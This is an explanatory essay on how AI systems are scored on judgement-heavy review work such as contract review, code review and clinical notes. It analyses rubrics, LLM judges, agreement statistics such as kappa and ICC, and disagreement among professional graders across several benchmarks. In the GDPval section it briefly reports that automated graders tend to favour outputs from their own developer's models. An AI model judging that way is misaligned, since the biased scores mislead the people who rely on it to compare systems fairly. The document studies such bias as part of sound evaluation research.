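# When automated verifiers and professionals disagree: scoring AI on review tasks that call for judgement

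## Review tasks that call for judgement, and how they are scored

Professionals spend much of their time checking what other people have written. A lawyer reads a draft contract before the client signs it, a software engineer reads a colleague's change to a program before it goes live, and a doctor reads a consultation note before it enters the patient's record. AI systems built on large language models (LLMs, programs trained on large amounts of text) now do all three kinds of review. Companies that build or buy these systems want to know which one reviews best, and they often rely on a score from another program.

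A score is easiest to trust when a machine can check the answer. When an AI system repairs a fault in a program, a test suite (a set of small programs that run the repaired code and compare the results with the expected ones) shows whether the repair works. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeReviewBench* that no such test exists for the comment a reviewer leaves on a repair. The comment should be correct, but its usefulness also depends on whether the programmer already knew about the problem, on the project's priorities and on how the team reads such remarks.

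In a *judgement-heavy review task*, someone examines material and decides what is wrong or important in it, and competent professionals may defensibly reach different answers. A single job often includes some parts that call for this kind of judgement and others that don't. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) build their code review benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) around verifiable defects that cause faults. They leave out stylistic preferences and note that even expert reviewers disagree about design and maintainability. Writing code also calls for judgement that test suites don't assess. In the 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, agents of early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks and often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood because of its formatting, thin test coverage or general quality.

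Legal work and clinical notes also have some qualities that can be checked against a fixed answer and others that call for judgement. Older legal benchmarks required a label or a multiple-choice answer, so they measured quality by whether a model recovered a predefined answer, according to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A memo of advice has no predefined answer, and even the result in court is a poor guide to a brief's quality, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission in a clinical note as information that the consultation established and the note fails to record. Anyone with the transcript can check whether a fact is missing, but deciding whether leaving it out was a fault is harder, because a concise note may legitimately omit things. The paper therefore also grades each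 missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.

### What prioritisation adds

A reviewer who has found the problems still has to choose which to raise, in what order and how strongly. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one such task from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. The other side has sent back a services agreement with a fresh round of changes. The AI system should accept the points on which the parties have already converged, keep negotiating over service credits, reject a new right to terminate after a single bad month, and refer the choice of governing law to someone more senior. Objecting to every change would be a poor review, even if the system had spotted them all.

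Reviews can raise too many issues. Engineers who used AI reviewers on live projects told Pereira and colleagues that noisy comments slowed them down and made them slower to adopt the tools. Leaving out something important can do more harm, even if every statement in the review is true. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, which supplies expert-made data to AI developers, includes a task in which a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000, but she could lose it if the sale slips past the end of August 2027, which she has not asked about. OpenAI's Astra model never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five.

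An invented example shows why reviews are hard to score. Two AI systems review a contract with ten issues. The only critical issue is a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party end the contract if the client's company gets a new owner. Three issues are moderate, such as a low cap on damages, and six are minor, such as an out-of-date address for notices.

| Severity | Issues in the contract | System X reports | System Y reports |
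|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Minor | 6 | 1 | 6 |

System X reports the critical issue, two of the moderate ones and one minor one. System Y misses the critical issue and reports the other nine. Whoever designs the scoring has to decide how many minor findings make up for a missed critical one, because the table doesn't contain that information.

### From the task to the score

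An example from *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) shows the whole scoring process. The AI system reviews change-of-control clauses for the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The *task* consists of a short instruction from a partner in the law firm and a folder of documents, including eight important contracts and other papers that may or may not matter. The *output* is a memo for the deal team and the board, with an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each risk and advice on what to do about it.

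The memo is scored against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric by their level of detail. A holistic rubric consists of one overall judgement, an analytic rubric of a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric of a yes or no on each of many small propositions. Harvey's rubric is atomic. Its 57 criteria cover nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents, with four to nine criteria for each. One criterion is whether the memo notes that a particular licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. A harder one is whether it calculates the total financial exposure. Rubrics can also deduct points, as Yang and colleagues' do for invented or irrelevant material.

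An *automated verifier*, which is any program that scores an AI system's work without a human, then applies the rubric. It can be a test suite or an *LLM judge*, a large language model that receives the work, the criteria and an instruction to grade. Some benchmarks combine fixed checks with a judge. The contract compliance task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a fixed rule to match the violations a system reports against a reference list, and an LLM judge to assess whether the reasons given for each violation are sound. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly treats a code review as a list of findings, each with a location, type, severity and description, that can be compared with a list of known issues.

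The verifier returns a *verdict* on each criterion, and a rule turns the verdicts into a *total*. The rule may be an average, a weighted sum or a pass mark. Surge AI requires 95% of the criteria. Harvey requires all of them, arguing that a report with eight of the ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside company's run of Harvey's benchmark on 120 unpublished tasks, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first. It met 96.3% of the criteria but met all of them on only 27.08% of the tasks. Most of this drop comes from requiring many criteria at once. If a system had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently of the rest, it would meet all 57 with probability 0.963<sup>57</sup>, or about 12%. The real figure is higher, probably because failures cluster in certain tasks and some rubrics are shorter.

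A verifier's mistakes matter more under the same rule, because a single disputed item can change a whole answer from a pass to a fail. In *VADE* (2026), two professionals regraded 60 answers in finance and law. An LLM judge agreed with them on 96.7% of the individual items but on only 81.7% of the whole answers.

The final result is the *reward score*, a number that represents the quality of the work. The name comes from training, where a developer adjusts a model so that it earns higher scores. Scale AI, a data company, warns that once verifiers supply training rewards as well as test results, their errors directly degrade the models trained on them. Scores are also used to compare systems. Vals AI averages the results of two LLM judges to rank 44 models. Muse Ember comes second by tasks completed and fifth by criteria met, so the ranking depends on how the total is calculated, even when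 the memos, rubric and judges stay the same.

### Reliability and validity

The *reliability* of such a score is how little it changes with the grader, the run or the occasion. Its *validity* is how far it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec of Cornell make the same distinction in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), and they object to treating agreement between graders, usually expressed in a statistic such as kappa, as proof of quality. Graders may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

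Validity also depends on how a score is used. The professional standards for testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A verifier that only counted the issues a review reports would be highly reliable, because it would return the same two counts every time it was run on Systems X and Y. Those counts would be fair evidence about which system finds more issues, but very weak evidence about which one a client should trust before selling a company.

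Judgement-heavy work is also hard to score because there is no independent measure of quality to check the score against. Yang and colleagues argue that each grading method is a definition of quality, so it cannot serve as the standard for judging its rivals. In practice, researchers check a verifier against a *reference judgement*, a human verdict that may come from one expert, a majority or an average. This is sensible, but part of the problem remains because the human verdict is not an independent measure of quality either.

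Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, tracing each from the ability it is supposed to measure, through its tasks and scoring, to the claim its designers make. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence of validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Few of the benchmarks concern professional review, so these figures describe language model benchmarks in general.

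### Why a verifier and a professional may disagree

A verifier and an experienced lawyer may give different verdicts on the same memo. Research on annotation, the work of labelling data by hand, has long sorted such disagreements by source. Aroyo and Welty's scheme, which *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adopts, attributes them to the material, the guidelines and the person labelling. Harvey and colleagues list five sources, including error, ambiguous instructions and subjectivity. Scoring AI reviews requires separating only three causes: the verifier is wrong, the rubric is unclear or incomplete, or professionals legitimately differ.

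*The verifier is wrong* when the rubric settles the answer and the program gives a different one. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a planted flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design of the judge. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A judge can also identify an error and still score the answer too high. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes two graded mathematics answers for which the judge named the student's key error but awarded too many marks. Sometimes the cause is a simple technical fault. Vals AI found that the software passing contracts to its judges dropped the tracked changes, so the judges could not see which words a system had inserted or deleted.

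*The rubric is unclear or incomplete* when careful graders can apply it faithfully and still disagree, or when it omits something that matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives a clear example from essays in the Thai bar examination. Three human examiners and three LLM judges agreed on which citation a candidate had failed to give. But one examiner put the answer in a low band, two put it in a high one and the three LLM judges put it in the middle, because the regulations did not say where such an answer belonged. Incompleteness is just as common a worry in code review. Zhang and colleagues report that each time experts reviewed the same 50 code changes again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, and the list showed no sign of stabilising. A system that reports one of those issues before it is on the list gets no credit,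 and may lose marks for a false alarm.

*Professionals legitimately differ* when the work contains a defensible alternative, meaning a well-argued answer that departs from the reference but that a competent professional would accept. Often the difference depends on whom the review is for. *AppSci-Bench* pairs each contract with one of four policy profiles, including a risk-averse one and one that protects intellectual property, and the profile determines which rules apply. Without a stated profile, two lawyers could return different lists of violations and both be right. Professionals also differ in taste. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) recruited expert graders to judge work from 44 occupations, and they often weighed structure, style and relevance alongside correctness. A checklist also reflects its writer's priorities. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a study of a Japanese legal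 model, training on spotting planted problems in contracts did not carry over to checklists drawn from an official commentary, which stressed consequences particular to start-ups, such as a later sale or stock market listing.

The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. A faulty judge needs to be repaired or replaced, while a vague criterion needs to be rewritten. Treating every disagreement as somebody's mistake can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting annotators' work and refusing to pay for it, when the instructions or the data were the more likely cause.

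Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for subjectivity as well as ambiguity, whereas *From Disagreement to Understanding* treats disagreement as a sign of coexisting interpretations that should be kept. Each position seems right for some cases. If two lawyers differ because they imagine different clients, a sentence about the client's appetite for risk may resolve the disagreement. If they would advise the same client differently, writing one lawyer's view into the rubric produces agreement but causes the other's good work to be marked wrong.

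The three causes can look identical in a table of results. Suppose the verifier denies System X credit for reporting the low cap on damages, but a lawyer would have given it. The judge may have overlooked the passage. The criterion may ask whether the review "adequately addresses" the cap without saying whether the review must propose a new figure or only name the problem. Or the lawyer and the rubric's author may read the criterion the same way but disagree about whether this client needs a figure yet. In all three cases, the table shows an unmet criterion and a lawyer who disagrees, so telling the causes apart requires checking the review and the criterion's wording, and quite possibly consulting a second lawyer.

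## How agreement between graders is measured

When a lawyer and an automated verifier disagree about one criterion, someone can reread the memo to find out why. A benchmark produces thousands of verdicts, so researchers summarise how often the verifier and professionals agree in a statistic, then compare it with the same statistic for two professionals. If the numbers are close, researchers often conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but whether that follows depends on how they calculated both numbers.

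### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is *percent agreement*:

percent agreement = verdicts on which both graders agree ÷ all verdicts

Suppose a verifier and a lawyer each check the same 100 criteria on a batch of contract reviews. Both mark 85 as met and 5 as unmet. The verifier alone marks another 5 as met, and the lawyer alone marks the remaining 5 as met. They agree on 90% of the criteria, but they would agree on 82% by chance, because the work in this batch is strong and each grader marks 90 criteria as met. Two graders who each marked 90% of criteria as met at random would both choose "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and "unmet" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

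Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far two graders get beyond that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For this batch, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each grader had marked only half the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider in practice. For *VADE*, which builds professional tasks automatically, two reviewers with finance backgrounds checked 186 tasks, partly to see whether the scoring was fair. They agreed on 95.7% of the tasks. The first reviewer objected to 9 tasks and the second to 3, but both objected to only 2 of the 10 that drew any objection. Because both accepted nearly every task, they would agree on 93.7% by chance, so kappa is only 0.32.

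Kappa tends to fall when one verdict is rare, even if the graders are just as careful, so kappas from batches with very different pass rates are hard to compare. Publishing the counts for each combination of verdicts helps, because readers can then see which verdicts the graders disagree about.

### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

Many graders give points instead of a yes or no, and researchers then often report the correlation between their scores. Suppose Lawyer A gives three memos 6, 9 and 12 points, and Lawyer B gives the same memos 9, 12 and 15. The correlation is a perfect 1 even though Lawyer B gives every memo three more points, because correlation uses only the difference between each grade and that grader's own average. Both lawyers place the memos three points below their average, on it and three points above it.

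If Lawyer A is right, every grade from Lawyer B is wrong by the same amount. With a pass mark of 10, Lawyer A passes one memo and Lawyer B passes two. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) makes the same point about law exams, where such an error doesn't affect the ranking but can decide who passes. A verifier that is equally generous to every AI system can therefore rank them correctly while rating far too many of their memos fit to use.

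The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can take a constant gap into account. It splits the variation in grades into three parts: W, the variance between the pieces of work; G, the variance between strict and lenient graders; and E, everything else. For one grader, and for the average of k graders, the formulas are:

single-rater ICC = W ÷ (W + G + E)

averaged ICC = W ÷ (W + (G + E) ÷ k)

In the example, W is 9, the variance of 6, 9 and 12. The lawyers' averages are 9 and 12, so G is 4.5, and E is zero because the gap between the lawyers never changes. The single-rater ICC is 9 ÷ 13.5 = 0.67, and the ICC for the two lawyers' average is 9 ÷ 11.25 = 0.80. Another version of the ICC leaves out G and would give 1 here. A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the version.

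The figure is higher for an average of several graders because their differences in strictness and their mistakes partly cancel out. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, the figure was 0.58 for a single US law professor and 0.96 for the average of 17. An average grade is therefore a much steadier standard for judging a verifier than a single professional's grade.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that correlation with human scores has become the main test of LLM judges. They object that the human scores often come from vague instructions and inconsistent definitions of quality. They also cite evidence that the correlation can look artificially high when the human graders are very uncertain, which is a particular worry for tasks that call for judgement.

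### GDPval and its automated grader

OpenAI's *GDPval* has unusually good human data for work of this kind. For each of its 220 public tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation see the original request and reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three professionals compared each attempt with a human expert's work, giving nine comparisons per model per task. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

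Because this is slow and expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader on OpenAI's GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. A grader's score is 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human expert's and 0.5 for a tie. If H is a professional's score and A is the automated grader's, their agreement is:

agreement = the mean of 1 − |H − A|

Agreement between two graders counts as 1 if they give identical scores, 0.5 if one gives a tie and the other a clear preference, and 0 if they have opposite preferences. Agreement between professionals is calculated using every pair of people who graded the same piece of work.

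The automated grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These figures exclude 12 tasks that the grader often could not handle, such as those requiring internet access. Professionals also disagreed about work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. When other experts reviewed it, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

The automated grader agreed with professionals less often than average on outputs from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. For anyone comparing AI companies, this may matter more than the five-point gap, because a consistent preference for one company's models would not average out over many tasks, as random disagreements tend to.

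Blinded comparison by professionals remains the recommended way to grade work on the benchmark. When Patwardhan and colleagues presented the benchmark at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, they still offered the automated grader as a public service but did not consider it a full substitute for experts.

Both agreement figures include agreement by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa, which corrects for chance, because their scores are ordered, with a tie ranking between a win and a loss. However, weighted kappa handles ordered scores by giving partial credit when two scores are close, as their own formula does. Calculating weighted kappa requires the share of wins, ties and losses that each grader awards.

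Suppose, for illustration, that every grader, human or automated, gives the AI 40% wins, 8% ties and 52% losses. This is close to the result for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Two graders choosing at random in these proportions would take opposite sides with probability 2 × 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.416, losing a full point each time. Exactly one would declare a tie with probability 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147, in which case they would lose half a point. The expected loss is about 0.49, so chance agreement is about 51%.

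| Comparison | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance (assumed shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader and professional | 65.7% | (0.657 − 0.510) ÷ 0.490 = 0.30 |
| Two professionals | 70.8% | (0.708 − 0.510) ÷ 0.490 = 0.40 |

The automated grader reaches 93% of the professionals' level of agreement before the correction and about three quarters of their level after it. The professionals' own corrected figure also looks modest.

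Agreement was highest on the work of less capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues explain that this work is easier to tell apart from a human expert's. That is plausible, but graders will also often agree by chance when a model nearly always loses. If a model wins 12% of comparisons, ties 4% and loses 84%, for example, chance agreement is 76%. A raw agreement of 80% would then be only 0.17 when corrected for chance.

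### Items and whole answers

A percentage also depends on what counts as one verdict. In the regrading of 60 answers from *VADE* described earlier, one reviewer with a finance background and one with a legal background took 30 each. They had the same materials as the judges, including the scoring criteria and the reference analysis, but did not see the judges' rulings. The published counts make it possible to work out both kappas:

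| | Scored items | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 632 | 60 |
| Both pass | 573 | 24 |
| Both fail | 38 | 25 |
| Only the judge passes | 13 | 6 |
| Only the reviewer passes | 8 | 5 |
| Agreement | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Chance agreement | 85.8% | 50.0% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.63 |

An answer passes only if every item passes, so a dispute over one item can change the result for the whole answer. Each answer has about ten and a half items on average. If the 21 disputed items had been distributed at random, roughly 30% of the answers would have contained at least one. The graders disagreed on only 18% of whole answers, presumably because disputes cluster in certain answers and because an answer that has already failed on another item fails however the dispute is resolved.

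Kappa falls from 0.77 for individual items to 0.63 for whole answers, a much smaller drop than in raw agreement. Most items pass, so agreement on them is easy to reach by chance, whereas the sample of whole answers contained equal numbers that the judge had passed and failed. Someone deciding whether a memo is ready to send needs the whole-answer figure, and the 96.7% agreement on items is little help with that decision. Neither figure supports a claim of human-level agreement, because only one person graded each answer and disagreement between humans was therefore not measured.

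### Matching one professional or a consensus

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems produce the spreadsheets, slides and memos that junior investment bankers make. Its verifier can open the files and run code to check them. To test the verifier, two experienced bankers independently graded 1,356 criteria across 13 tasks, and a third person settled their disagreements to produce a consensus.

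| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Banker 1 and Banker 2 | 84.6% | 0.692 |
| Banker 1 and the consensus | 90.9% | 0.815 |
| Banker 2 and the consensus | 85.8% | 0.717 |
| Verifier and the consensus | 88.2% | 0.756 |

The verifier's 88.2% agreement with a consensus is not directly comparable to the 84.6% agreement between individual human graders, because a consensus is easier to match. This weakens Lau and colleagues' claim that the verifier is on par with human agreement and even matches human grades more consistently than a second human grader would.

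Suppose every criterion has one right verdict, and each grader, human or machine, independently reaches it 90% of the time. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. The majority verdict of three human graders is right 97.2% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. A verifier agrees with that majority 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of the time. This is almost six points higher than the agreement rate between two humans, even though the verifier is exactly as accurate as each of them.

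Comparing the verifier with the bankers' own consensus figures creates the opposite problem, because each banker helped to make the consensus. In the simplified example, a member of the three-person panel agrees with its majority 91% of the time, compared with 87.8% for an equally good outsider. Lau and colleagues mix the two kinds of comparison in their range of human kappas, where 0.69 is for the two bankers and 0.82 is for Banker 1 and the consensus. A fairer test would compare the verifier with each banker separately and set the results beside the 84.6%, but they don't report those results.

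The percentages of criteria on which each banker matched the consensus add up to 176.7%, which is too low if the third person only settled disagreements. In that case, both bankers would match the consensus wherever they agreed and exactly one would match it everywhere else, so the percentages would add up to 184.6%. Either the final labels differ from the bankers' shared verdict on about 4% of the criteria, or the percentages cover different sets of criteria.

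The 88.2% agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the verifier's errors, because a verifier that was too generous and one that was too strict could both reach it. The verifier passed 18.6% of the criteria that the consensus marked as unmet, but failed only about 7% of those marked as met. The published error rates imply that it passed about 62% of all criteria, whereas the consensus passed about 58%. It was most generous on criteria about following instructions, where it passed nearly 40% of those that the consensus marked as unmet.

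Another part of the study compared both rubric scores and bankers' ratings with the ratings of individual bankers. Bankers rated how close AI work was to something they could send to a superior. Work that scored above 80% on the rubric was 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable as work that scored lower. Work that one banker found acceptable was 3.68 times as likely to be acceptable to a second banker. These figures are more comparable, but Lau and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because it gave the best result on these same ratings, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

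Nagl finds that legal studies also rarely measure LLM judges' agreement with humans in the same way as the humans' agreement with one another, when they report both. In one legal research benchmark he describes, LLM judges reached kappas of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached 0.64 with one another.

### Testing whether a verifier can replace a person

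*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares an LLM with several people who have graded the same items. For each person in turn, the test checks whether the LLM or that person comes closer to the verdicts of the others. The LLM receives a small allowance because it costs less than a human. It passes if, with that allowance, it does at least as well as half or more of the people.

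Leaving one grader out removes both distortions, because the LLM and the person it might replace are scored against the same labels, none of which are their own. In the example with graders who are right 90% of the time, both would agree with each remaining grader 82% of the time, so the verifier's six-point advantage disappears. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* applied the procedure to six LLMs on ten datasets and found that the models could replace people in some cases but not others, and that the wording of the prompt affected how well a model judged.

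The original test was designed for data in which the same people grade every item. In professional benchmarks, the graders often differ from item to item, because a nurse cannot grade a lawyer's memo and experts have limited time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human grades for each, then replaces one of those grades with the LLM's. The LLM passes if a statistical test indicates that the mixed panels agree internally about as well as the all-human panels.

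The test often needs only about 100 items, so many benchmarks could use it. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups in *AltRA-Test*, and the result depended mainly on the task. A verifier that passes on contract reviews would therefore need to be tested again before anyone relied on it for clinical notes.

The value of passing the alternative annotator test depends on the human graders used for comparison. Nagl reports that the judge for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed against three experts whose agreement with one another had a weighted kappa of only 0.49. The judge could replace one of those experts by this standard, but the experts themselves often gave different grades. The test also rewards closeness to the other graders, so a judge can pass while regularly rejecting a defensible alternative that only a minority of experts would accept. Addressing this problem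 requires validation methods that allow several right answers.

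## How much professionals disagree with one another

Two professionals grading the same work for *GDPval* agree about 71% of the time, but that figure is an average across 44 occupations and doesn't show why they disagree the other 29% of the time. Studies in which many people grade the same work show more clearly how much graders differ and why.

### Law exams

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into the contracts exams of 16 American law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The ICCs quoted earlier, 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 16, come from this study.

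The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of an average of k graders is:

k r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

This formula is the averaged ICC from the previous section, written using only r and k. Nagl counts 17 professors, which gives 17 × 0.58 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 ÷ 10.28 = 0.96. Sixteen professors, one per school, would also give 0.96. Three would give 0.81, and seven would be needed to reach 0.90.

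Klein and Hart considered the professors' agreement high, but some of what the professors agreed on could be detected without knowing any law. The average grade from two laymen correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average, and a combination of the student's admission test score and the length of the answer correlated at 0.68. A single professor would correlate with the average of the others at about 0.75 (the square root of 0.58 × 0.96). A verifier that rewarded length could therefore match the professors' grades fairly well compared with a real law professor. Length may partly reflect substance, though. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) re-examined 79 of these essays in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* and found that high grades went with writing about major rather than minor issues and with arguing both sides.

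German law exams use a scale from 0 to 18 points. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every correction a different grade", 2024), Hufeld asked 23 people to each grade ten of 15 students' answers to a mock exam in administrative law. Nearly all the graders were working on a doctorate in law, had finished one or had done well in a state exam. Hufeld gave them the facts of the case and a model solution, but deliberately gave no grading instructions. Each answer received 15 or 16 grades, and the highest and lowest were 6.47 points apart on average.

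The range of 6.47 points is the gap between the two most extreme graders out of 15 or so, and it would grow if more people took part. If the grades for an answer follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.85 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about two points on average. Under the same assumption, 41% of grades would fall within one point of the answer's average, close to the 42% that Hufeld calculated. A two-point difference is still large, since most of the named grades on the German scale are only three points wide.

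More recent German figures are similar. Nagl reports a single-grader ICC of 0.63 for three reviewers who graded case solutions without seeing one another's marks. In another mock exam he describes, a points scheme reduced the spread between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94.

### Noise, severity and principle

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many judges grade the same student papers. More than half of the variability in the grades came from random variation or the preferences of individual judges.

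*Random noise* is the part of a grade that would change if the same person graded the same work again. A lawyer might give a contract review 7 points on Monday and 6 on Friday because she read it faster the second time. Averaging many grades removes most of this noise.

*Severity* is a steady difference in strictness, like the three-point gap between Lawyers A and B in the previous section. It doesn't change the ranking if the same panel grades every AI system. But if a lawyer who always gives two points less than her colleagues grades only System X, that system loses two points for reasons unrelated to its work.

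*Principled disagreement* occurs when graders have different, defensible views of what good work is. In the two contract reviews from the first section, System X reported the critical change-of-control clause but few minor issues, whereas System Y missed the clause and reported everything else. Five lawyers consider Y's omission unacceptable, so they give X 8 points and Y 4. Five others would always check change of control themselves and want help with the rest, so they give X 4 and Y 8. Both systems average 6, which looks like a tie even though all ten lawyers saw a clear winner. Recruiting a hundred more lawyers with the same mix of views would only make the tie look more certain.

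An ICC can't separate noise from principled disagreement when each person grades each piece of work once. In the ICC formula, severity goes into G, but noise and principled disagreement both go into E. The Spearman-Brown formula treats all of E as error that a larger panel would average away. To tell noise from principled disagreement, researchers have to get people to grade the same work twice, look for patterns in who disagrees about what, or ask the graders for their reasons.

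### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for patterns in how experts disagreed and asked for their reasons. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings.

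They still agreed much less than the law professors. The single-rater ICC was 0.269 across all ratings, and the ICC for the three raters' average was only 0.525, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For individual factors, the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most damage. On average, their ratings differed from the group's mean by about 0.60 points when the risk was encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.46 points when it was punishing behaviour related to ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is statistically significant but modest (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26 points).

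Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists held different clinical positions and applied them consistently. Their best evidence is the ratings for boundaries, which are far less scattered than careless scoring would have made them. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Psychiatrist A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4.

Interviews after the rating showed that the gap came from two different rules, both defensible. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them, and was surprised how few did. C reasoned that an AI knows nothing about a user's isolation or access to care, so it should always state its limits. A was judging what one message could reasonably achieve, and was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

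The psychiatrists also described broader differences. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if its coldness made someone close the chat. C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another.

Some of the statistical evidence is weaker than Jafari and colleagues suggest. A's ratings were higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, but that could be just because C graded more severely. Jafari and colleagues also infer from a negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries (another agreement statistic, negative when graders agree less than expected by chance) that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant gap between graders is enough to make alpha negative. If one grader always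 gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither scored lower when the other scored higher.

The harm ratings would help to rule out the possibility that C was simply a harsher rater, but the paper describes their scale in two incompatible ways. C gave the highest scores for both the severity and the likelihood of harm, averaging above 4.7. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger. If so, C may just have been harsher on every factor. However, their methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor. On that reading, C was the most lenient about harm and the strictest about boundaries, and no single adjustment for harshness could correct that. This second reading seems more likely, since the first would mean that C rated nearly every reply as gravely harmful.

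The study is also small, and only one psychiatrist held each position. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards. None of them rated the same reply twice, so the amount of random noise is unknown. Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing information. B pointed out that each psychiatrist had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and might imagine someone different. A description of the user could have resolved those disagreements.

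For boundaries, though, there is a strong case that the disagreement was principled. Requiring an explicit disclaimer in the rubric would probably have brought the ratings closer, but only by adopting C's rule. Averaging doesn't avoid the choice between standards either. When A gives 4 and C gives 2, the mean of 3 represents neither psychiatrist's standard. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of 25 would raise the pooled reliability to 0.90, but its average would depend on how many members shared A's standard and how many shared C's.

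### A case of high agreement

Experts in traditional Chinese medicine agreed far more closely. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 60 real outpatient cases to 16 language models and 60 practising doctors, with six doctors on each case. Five senior specialists scored the reports from 1 to 5 on nine aspects without knowing who or what had written them. The ICCs for their scores ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis.

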